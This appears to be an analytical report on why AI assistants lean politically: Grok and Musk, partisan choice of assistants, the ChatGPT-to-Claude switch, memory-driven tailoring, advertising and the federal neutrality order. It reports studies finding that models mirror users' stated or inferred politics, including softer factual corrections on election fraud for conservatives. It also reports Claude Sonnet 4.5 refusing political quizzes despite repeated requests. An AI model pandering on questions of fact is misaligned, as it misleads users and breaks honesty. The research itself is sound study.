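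The sources Grok uses also depend on the task. When Convovo asked for a single candidate, the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in the search results behind 23% of Grok's answers. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok relied heavily on The New York Times. Musk, or a company catering thoroughly to conservative readers, would be unlikely to choose that newspaper for them, so much of what Grok says about politics may come from ordinary search results that nobody at xAI selected.

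To separate the two explanations, researchers need subjects on which Musk and his customers disagree. One is Trump, with whom Musk fell out in 2025. Grok's answers about Trump should have stayed friendly during the quarrel if Grok followed conservative customers, and cooled if it followed Musk. Another is immigration, since Musk has defended visas for skilled foreign workers that many Republican voters want to restrict. Until someone makes such comparisons, the timing makes Musk the more likely cause of the 2025 changes. Demand may have made those changes less risky, because a company whose customers already lean right is unlikely to lose many of them by moving its product in that direction.

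### Whether Republicans and Democrats use different assistants

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used a chatbot in February 2026, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

Republicans and Democrats also seem to choose similar brands. EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. These figures are well above Pew's estimate that 44% of all adults have ever used it, so EMI's respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people. Even so, the survey doesn't support the idea that Republicans avoid ChatGPT because of its left-leaning answers.

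The split is much clearer among people who work in politics. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 of the association's members.

| Tool | Democratic consultants | Republican consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% | 10 points |
| Gemini | 48% | 56% | 8 points |
| Claude | 45% | 34% | 11 points |
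| Copilot | 16% | 33% | 17 points |
| Grok | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| A custom-built political tool | 3% | 14% | 11 points |

With about 96 consultants from each party, the differences for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are small enough to be chance, but those for Grok, Copilot and custom-built tools are too large. Copilot has the second-largest gap in the table, but politics is an unlikely reason because nobody markets it as a conservative assistant. Republican consultants may work in offices that use more Microsoft software. A similar nonpolitical reason could explain part of the gap for Grok, though Grok's marketing makes a political explanation more plausible. Two-thirds of the Republican consultants used ChatGPT, so most of those who used Grok probably added it to other tools instead of switching.

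In May the newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals and found a sharper division. Among Democrats, 82% used Claude and 43% used ChatGPT; among Republicans, the figures were 58% and 74%. Fourteen of the 18 Grok users were Republicans and one was a Democrat. In the March survey, Democrats had been more likely than Republicans to use ChatGPT. The reversal might reflect a boycott of ChatGPT that spring, but the May survey was small and the two surveys had different respondents.

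Even a party organisation may choose an assistant for practical reasons. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT or Claude but lets them use Gemini. An official told Axios that Gemini fits well with the committee's existing tools (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

Differences in jobs, rather than politics, can also produce a partisan gap in AI use. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) compares how often Democrats and Republicans use AI at work, based on Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at least weekly. But 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and Democrats more often worked in occupations where AI is useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education, industries and occupations, the gap disappeared.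 A newer version of the paper extends the data to early 2026 and finds that, after accounting for these factors, Republicans use AI more often.

Bloom and Makridis's result is a warning for anyone who asks people which assistant they use, although their own study did not ask this. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* found that active use of Grok had risen by 4 percentage points among AI users without a degree and fallen by 7 points among those earning $100,000 or more. It also found that people increasingly associate Grok with casual conversation rather than practical tasks. Since Republicans are less likely than Democrats to have degrees, Grok's audience could become more Republican in this way even if none of the new users cared about its politics.

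### Reputation moves separately from the answers

Republicans and Democrats differ more in what they think of AI companies than in which assistants they use. In the Axios Harris Poll of May 2026, which scores the reputations of 100 prominent companies, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th, according to Axios.

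John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that every AI company except Anthropic had shifted to the right. He was describing the companies' reputations, and their models' answers don't fit that description. OpenAI's models leaned left in every recent test, yet Republicans like the company better than Democrats do.

The most likely reason is that people judge an AI company by news about its executives, contracts and relations with the president. Few people compare two assistants' answers about the death penalty. Changing a model's values might therefore do little to improve a company's standing with one party, and a company could still acquire a partisan reputation without changing them.

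### The switch from ChatGPT to Claude

In early 2026, many people changed assistants, or threatened to, because of what the companies had done. A campaign called QuitGPT began in early February, after official filings showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that raises money to support Trump. The marketing firm PushLeads says the campaign reportedly collected 700,000 pledges to cancel.

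Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February after refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted.

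The best data on what customers did next come from Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, or almost four times as often. Over the four days from Saturday, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Lee does not say how many people uninstalled the app, so even a large percentage increase could represent a small share of ChatGPT's users.

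The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but part of that was probably the usual weekend drop, since Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday and doubled on Sunday, but reviews are weak evidence of switching because people can leave a bad review and keep using the app.

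Claude gained far more in proportion. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and 25% on the first two days, which suggests that some of the new users paid. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memory from other assistants, which made switching easier.

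Claude could surge while ChatGPT barely shrank because ChatGPT was much larger. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%, while ChatGPT's loss would have been hard to distinguish from its normal fluctuations.

Some of Claude's rise also came before the dispute peaked. The app ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January, and by 22 February it had climbed about 100 places. Moving from around 20th to first takes many more downloads than moving from 124th to 20th, so the dispute probably mattered. But Claude was already gaining customers for other reasons, possibly including its new products and the QuitGPT campaign.

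The boycott's own totals are much less reliable than these counts. Cripps, in *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy*, states as fact that more than 2.5 million users boycotted ChatGPT. Pledging to cancel or showing support online takes little effort, and someone who pledges may never cancel. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of the roughly 900 million users Digiday says ChatGPT had at the time.

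### How long the change lasted

In three surveys that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Claude was the only assistant in the surveys with a statistically significant upward trend, but the result was borderline and would not have been significant after a correction for testing ten services. The first survey began three days after the uninstalls surged, so it probably included some people who had already switched, and the rise since February may have been larger. Epoch AI did not ask people why they used Claude and says it cannot attribute the increase to any event.

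The boycott had no visible effect on ChatGPT's overall growth. Its weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by November, about a third more than in the spring. YouGov (2026) found that ChatGPT was still American AI users' preferred AI brand in July, though EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* reports that its advantage was narrowing. Claude's share of visits to AI websites grew about fivefold in the year to October, far more than the boycott alone could plausibly explain, since Claude's survey figures moved little between mid-March and April.

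### What the customers were reacting to

Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) traces the anger to the timing of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. None of the complaints that started the boycott were about ChatGPT's answers.

Some people in both parties sympathised with Anthropic, though more Democrats than Republicans did. In a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, half of the people who had heard of the dispute thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach. The share was 57% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, while 44% of Republicans thought the penalty was necessary for national security. The poll took place two days before Anthropic lost the contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found in March that nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over the defence secretary,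 Pete Hegseth.

Many of the people who left do not seem to have chosen their new assistant for its politics. Those who objected to Brockman's donation presumably disliked Trump, yet they moved to an assistant that was less left-leaning than ChatGPT, both in the Post's later test and in the public's ratings from the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

Customers who switch over a company's values can reward its principles without changing what its model says about politics. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract before it could know how consumers would respond, so the surge in downloads did not cause its refusal. The company might have expected some goodwill, and the goodwill it received now gives it a commercial reason to keep the same limits.

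## Assistants that adjust their answers to each user

Customers who dislike an assistant's politics have less reason to switch if it changes its answers to suit them. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one edition for everyone, an assistant can tailor each answer at almost no extra cost. A company can therefore serve a divided public with one product, rather than splitting the market as cable television did.

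Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers shows what the company gains by tailoring answers to each user's beliefs. Suppose the facts are at 0, half the users believe −1, and half believe 1. Each user's discomfort is the squared distance between the answer and the facts (spin) plus the squared distance between the answer and the user's belief (disagreement). A neutral answer gives every user a discomfort of 1. An answer halfway between the facts and the user's belief gives 0.25 from spin and 0.25 from disagreement, so tailoring halves every user's discomfort.

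But a right-wing user who gets the answer meant for the left loses 2.5, so tailoring answers this strongly beats neutrality only if the company guesses users' politics correctly more than 75% of the time. A less certain company should tailor less. If it guesses correctly 70% of the time, its best slant is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and users' average dislike falls by only 8%. A company catering to demand should therefore adjust answers a lot for users who state their politics and only slightly for those whose politics it has to guess.

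### What an assistant knows about its user

Some users say outright which party they support, and others reveal it by how they describe an issue. ChatGPT also builds a memory from past conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which ChatGPT had created without being asked. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini can draw on a user's web searches, and that Meta's assistant can draw on Facebook and Instagram activity.

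Users can also pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", an option OpenAI added after some customers found GPT-5 cold. These settings change the assistant's manner more than its politics, and users choose them knowingly.

### When users state their politics

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how models respond to a user's stated identity. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 573 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They repeated each question with up to 22 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They collected 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

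To compare answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between lists. Every model they analysed gave answers that varied to some degree with the user's identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most and GPT-4's generally least, while GPT-4o's were especially sensitive to the user's political party.

The facts in the answers changed less than their presentation. When a self-described Republican asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened with Republican priorities, including "lowering costs" and "increasing consumer choice". A Democrat got an answer that opened with the Democratic position and described the Republican one as "market-based solutions". The distance measure cannot show whether answers generally moved toward the user's party. The models' answers also varied from day to day even when the question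 was the same.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured the direction in which models adjust their answers. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly.

| What the user said | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about politics | 70–77% |
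| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The models had less room to move left, which explains part of the asymmetry. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models also answer by default as if the person asking wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of this user mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. If they are right, part of the left lean that questionnaires measure is an adjustment to the user. But models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable evidence of what causes it.

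The test's wording may also overstate how much answers swing when a user merely mentions a party, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in that role.

Researchers have observed this mirroring since at least 2023, including outside the United States. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) found that ChatGPT-3.5 answered factual questions about public figures differently after learning the user's affiliation. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil also found models mirroring users' stated views.

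### When the assistant has to guess

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT and Grok respond to users who never state their ideology. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in three tones of voice. Each character argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines, and the researchers repeated every combination of character and tone 100 times.

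*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This figure probably overstates how much the chatbots catered to users' views, because the simulated users were told to win the argument and decided for themselves when the chatbot had agreed. A chatbot that gives way to persistent argument would score highly even if the user's politics had no effect on its answers.

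The questions at the end of each session are better evidence because their wording never varied. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" about 60% to 70% of the time to the most conservative character and more than 85% of the time to centrists and liberals. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the most conservative character. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time to every character. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adjust their answers where they can hedge without spreading obvious misinformation.

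Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than these characters. So they also searched 7,674 real political conversations with ChatGPT for 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored each side of the conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms). For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32. This shows that ChatGPT picks up users' vocabulary, but people also do this in ordinary conversation, often without changing their argument.

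### What memory changes

The midterm audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University measured how ChatGPT's memory affected its answers in people's own accounts. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, 160 participants in five states with competitive Senate races used a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the four answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans), without being told which had used memory.

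ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. To separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation, the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same memory setting. The first gap was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

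Both results are statistically clear but small. They imply that memory moved an answer toward the user's party by about 0.08 points on average, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point. The answers given to a Democrat and a Republican would end up about 0.17 points further apart. The judges saw all four answers side by side, but a user who reads only one would be unlikely to notice such a difference.

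ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

Individual answers could change much more. An Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended voting for the Democrat. Memory made the Republican's answer more balanced and the Democrat's less balanced. If the default answer leans left, a small shift toward each user's party can make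 answers fairer for Republicans and less fair for Democrats.

These results are preliminary and may understate personalisation as a whole, because even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name, general location and usage data.

Other research suggests that memory has little political effect unless the model correctly infers the user's views. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then rate political explanations that two models wrote with and without access to those conversations. Explanations reflected a student's views more closely when the model had inferred those views accurately, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini described 71% of the students' views at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

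### Design or by-product

The audits provide little evidence about why assistants tailor their answers. They fit the prediction that a company serving demand would tailor answers strongly to the politics users state and weakly to the politics it guesses they hold. But almost any system that uses context would do the same, because a clear statement gives it more information than a few scattered hints.

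Several details suggest that ChatGPT's adjustments to users are a by-product, not a design choice. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the most left-wing of five characters 39% of its recommendations for health-food restaurants, when an even split would have been 20%. They suggest that the model learned such stereotypes from its training text. OpenAI seems unlikely to have designed this pattern. In the real conversations, ChatGPT's vocabulary also changed when the same person's vocabulary changed between chats, so it was responding more to the wording of the current chat than to a stable impression of the user.

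Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with simulated users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding a long conversation also raised it, by about 2 points, even when the conversation had been with someone else, though a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered it. The increase after a stranger's conversation suggests that the models were not only fitting their answers to the user.

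A by-product can still persist because customers like it. Developers seem able to limit this one, since the effect of the profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In Jain and colleagues' tests of personal advice, memory increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Developers who leave the effect in place may be responding to demand, or may have other priorities.

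A company could test demand for tailored political answers by running an A/B test that turns off memory only for political questions. If fewer users returned when memory was off, demand would be helping to sustain the tailoring, whatever originally caused it. If return rates stayed the same, the company would have no commercial reason to keep it.

### Service or pandering

The case for tailoring is strongest when the right answer depends on what the user values. A voter who cares most about the cost of living needs different advice on whom to vote for than one who cares most about abortion. An assistant that gave both the same advice would be less useful and no more truthful. Cen and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between responding to users and staying neutral.

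That defence does not cover questions of fact. Whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020 does not depend on the user's values, so an assistant that gives liberals a firmer "no" than it gives conservatives is pandering. Much tailoring falls between these cases, because an assistant can get every fact right and still choose which to put first for each user.

Stanford researcher Andrew Hall argues in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that assistants should let users choose a political perspective openly instead of inferring one. He reasons that people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the assistant, so a model that guesses what they want will drift toward agreement. He also thinks people will distrust assistants once they discover the hidden guessing. Partisans rated neutral answers highest in his own surveys, but he accepts that they may in the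 moment be drawn to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of labelled perspectives. He outlines three ways to add this to a commercial assistant, each with a drawback.

| Design | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Answer normally, then offer a view from a named perspective | Few people may take up the offer |
| Show answers from different perspectives side by side | More to read, and someone must choose the perspectives |
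| Have users choose a perspective before they start | A nuisance when most conversations aren't political, and users may stay in an echo chamber |

Companies would also have to decide who writes the perspectives. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, suggests that political groups or other third parties could do it, which would reduce the risk of caricature.

The proposal would make slant visible but not necessarily reduce it. A conservative who always picked the conservative perspective could get more one-sided answers than ChatGPT's memory now produces, but would know they were slanted. Companies that are open about slant may also lose business if users prefer an assistant that agrees with them without asking. Hall wants companies to measure how much use they would lose.

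A menu also would not stop an assistant's memory of a user from slanting the supposedly neutral first answer. Cen told Kulp that assistants could start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out user profiles when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. With either change, users could still ask for a political perspective but would not get one unrequested.

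## Businesses, advertisers and governments as customers

An assistant that adapts to its user must also satisfy whoever pays for it, who is often someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn more from businesses than from individual users. Advertisers have paid to reach ChatGPT's users since February 2026, and the US government's purchasing rules require political neutrality. AI companies sell much the same models to everyone, so a change that suits one kind of buyer can reach all the others.

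### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company earned the $16.3bn in the first half of the year from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, with nothing from advertising. Over the first nine months, metered use brought in 79% of revenue and subscriptions 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Metered use comes mainly from developers and companies, and employers buy some of the subscriptions, so individuals probably supply no more than about a fifth of revenue. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (PitchBook, 2026), published before the accounts, put the business share at 80%.

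About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. They spent an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of the roughly 40 million smaller customers. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. A company that provides 5% of Anthropic's revenue can ask for a meeting if it dislikes Claude's manner, which is a more direct way to object than the thumbs-down button available to subscribers.

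OpenAI depends more on consumers, though less than it did. Consumers provided 60% of its revenue at the start of 2026. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, announced the change in August.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts only its cut, about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Cloud customers are mostly businesses, so OpenAI's business share would look larger if it used Anthropic's method.

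### What businesses reward

Suppose an airline uses a model to help passengers change their flights, and one of them asks it about abortion. The airline does best if the model always politely declines to give an opinion, because passengers who agree with it won't buy more tickets, while those who disagree may complain or post a screenshot. In ChatGPT, an opinion might at least please the person who asked. The airline also wants the model to keep behaving as it did in testing, so a sudden change of personality like GPT-4o's would be a fault even if passengers enjoyed it.

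Legal uncertainty gives businesses another reason to want cautious AI models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports Anthropic's warning that nobody yet knows when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it. An airline, for example, would rather its agent refuse to promise a refund than promise too many.

This explains why businesses might want a cautious model, but it doesn't show that they ask for one. Friar said that OpenAI's business customers now focus on "cost per unit of intelligence". Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Claude to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Neither example concerns a model's values. Much business spending also goes on writing software, where a model's political opinions rarely come up. Employers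 pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude's enterprise plan for anything other than coding, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

Some business customers may want less cautious models. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Some may have broken rules unrelated to the model's values, such as a ban on reselling access. But if others wanted help that Anthropic forbids, enforcing the policy means turning away paying customers.

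### Why businesses can leave the default alone

A business that wants a particular tone can write its own system prompt instead of having the developer retrain the model. An airline, for example, can tell the model to be formal, discuss only flights and decline political questions. A children's publisher and a law firm can buy the same model and make it behave very differently. Both need the developer to provide a model that reliably follows their instructions. Business demand may therefore push developers more towards making models obedient than towards giving them any particular values.

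Convovo's election test fits this account. The ChatGPT app had declined to name a candidate, but GPT usually named one when accessed through the interface that businesses use. If business buyers had persuaded OpenAI to train political opinions out of the model, it should have declined in both. OpenAI seems to have put at least some of the caution into the consumer product, leaving business customers to add their own.

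A model's default behavior still matters on any topic the system prompt doesn't cover, and instructions about something else can change that behavior. Shops often tell their chatbots to keep answers short and simple, and GPT-5.5's political answers were far more one-sided under such instructions. A business that never thought about politics could therefore end up with a more one-sided assistant than the one its customers use at home.

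### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, before it sold any advertisements, OpenAI published its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The company promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it does not optimise for time spent. Ads would appear below an answer, clearly labelled, and never near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

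OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with American adults who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Free users could turn off ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. By October, a custom language model was inferring what users wanted from several messages, running auctions among advertisers and placing the ads, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the ad program covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

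Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Its ad sales were running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, Friar said in December (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, and promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of them.

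Newspapers and broadcasters funded by advertising have long faced two pressures, because their income depends on both how many ads people see and the price of each ad. People see more ads if they stay longer, which rewards content that holds their attention. But many advertisers don't want their brand next to controversy, so ads beside inoffensive content can sell for more.

In an assistant, the pressure to hold users' attention would favour flattery and teasers that invite another message, and the pressure to avoid repelling advertisers would favour mild answers on anything divisive. These pressures conflict in a newspaper, where outrage holds attention but repels advertisers, whereas an assistant can satisfy both by being warm and noncommittal.

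OpenAI's ban on ads near politics and mental health changes these incentives. The company earns no ad revenue from a long conversation about a user's despair or a court ruling, so it has no direct advertising reason to prolong one. It does gain if the user moves on to a subject where ads can appear, such as kitchen equipment. It also has an indirect incentive to keep users coming back for comfort, because they may see an ad in a later conversation about shoes.

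The promise that ads don't influence answers covers the risk of an advertiser paying for a recommendation, but it is harder to apply when a company chooses between versions of a model. A version that leads to more conversations about shopping will earn more, so a company that considers revenue when choosing a version will change the answers without any advertiser asking. OpenAI has not said that it does this. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures could miss such a change because users can still trust the new answers.

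Advertisers may also push for more. Advertising agencies said in August that they weren't getting results from ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). One way to improve results would be to bring ads closer to the answers, but OpenAI's rules forbid this.

Outsiders can test part of the promise because OpenAI introduced ads country by country. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from two English-speaking countries, one with ads and one without, and count how often it recommends products. A difference that appeared when ads arrived would suggest that OpenAI was adjusting answers for users who see ads. The comparison would miss a change to the underlying model, because that would affect both countries at once.

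### The US government as a buyer

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that fails to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

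The order is lopsided for a rule about neutrality, because all its examples of bias come from the left. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

The detailed instructions to agencies were milder. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

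| What the agency asks the seller for | When |
|---|---|
| Rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its risks, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers | Always |
| Results of tests for political bias, and how the seller ran them | If the agency decides it needs more |
| System prompts, and steps in training that affect accuracy | If the agency decides it needs more |
| Changes the seller made to satisfy a foreign government | If the agency decides it needs more |

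An agency can therefore buy a model without asking for any test results on political bias. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that sellers evaluate themselves and that agencies must revise existing contracts only where "practicable". She also points out that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after a coalition of civil society groups, including her own, complained that it was neither objective nor neutral. If officials mainly penalize bias against one side, sellers will learn to avoid offending that side.

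These rules work through purchasing, so they are a form of demand. A company that dislikes them can decline to sell to the government, but it could not avoid a law that binds every seller in the country. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But Trump also urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports, and few customers can back up a request with the powers of a state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company can lose more than one sale by refusing this customer.

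The first contracts were worth very little money. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI's contract cost $1. At those prices, the companies were seeking later sales or goodwill. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) suggests that the order could affect the whole industry because the federal government buys so much.

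But a seller can comply without changing its public model, by giving agencies a version with an extra system prompt. Vought lists customisable instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, adding a short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant Americans saw in a model's answers. Hickok notes that the public cannot see what "government versions" the companies supply, so outsiders who test the ordinary products may not be testing what agencies use.

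Researchers have found little political change in the ordinary products. Brookings compared seven chatbots' quiz results with earlier results and found no meaningful shift to the right in the mainstream assistants except Grok, whose changes are better explained by Musk's own interventions. Those tests appear to predate Vought's instructions. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after the order, scored almost the same as GPT-4o on the Political Compass in English, and ChatGPT still leaned left in the Post's test three months after the March deadline.

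Claude did change in one respect. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, while Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, often refused despite repeated requests. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose an option, it sometimes called the choice arbitrary. Refusing to take sides would suit a federal buyer, but it would suit the airline just as well, and Anthropic may think an assistant should stay out of politics.

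### Whether the source of revenue shows in the answers

If paying customers shape a model's values, companies that earn mainly from businesses should sell more reserved assistants than companies that earn mainly from consumers. The political tests allow a rough comparison.

| Assistant | Developer's main source of revenue | 30-word answers giving only left-leaning arguments (June 2026) | Response to Brookings' political quizzes (2025) |
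|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Businesses | 43% | Sonnet 4.5 often refused |
| ChatGPT | Consumers until mid-2026, now businesses by a small margin | 80% | Answered, sometimes after repeated requests |
| Gemini | Advertisers, mostly through Google's other products | 7% | Consistently refused |

Claude is more reserved than ChatGPT, as the theory predicts, but Gemini is more reserved than either, and Google does not depend mainly on business customers. Advertisers' dislike of controversy could explain Gemini's reserve, but their interest in holding people's attention could have explained the opposite result. With three companies and so many possible influences, an explanation based on revenue could be found for almost any ranking.

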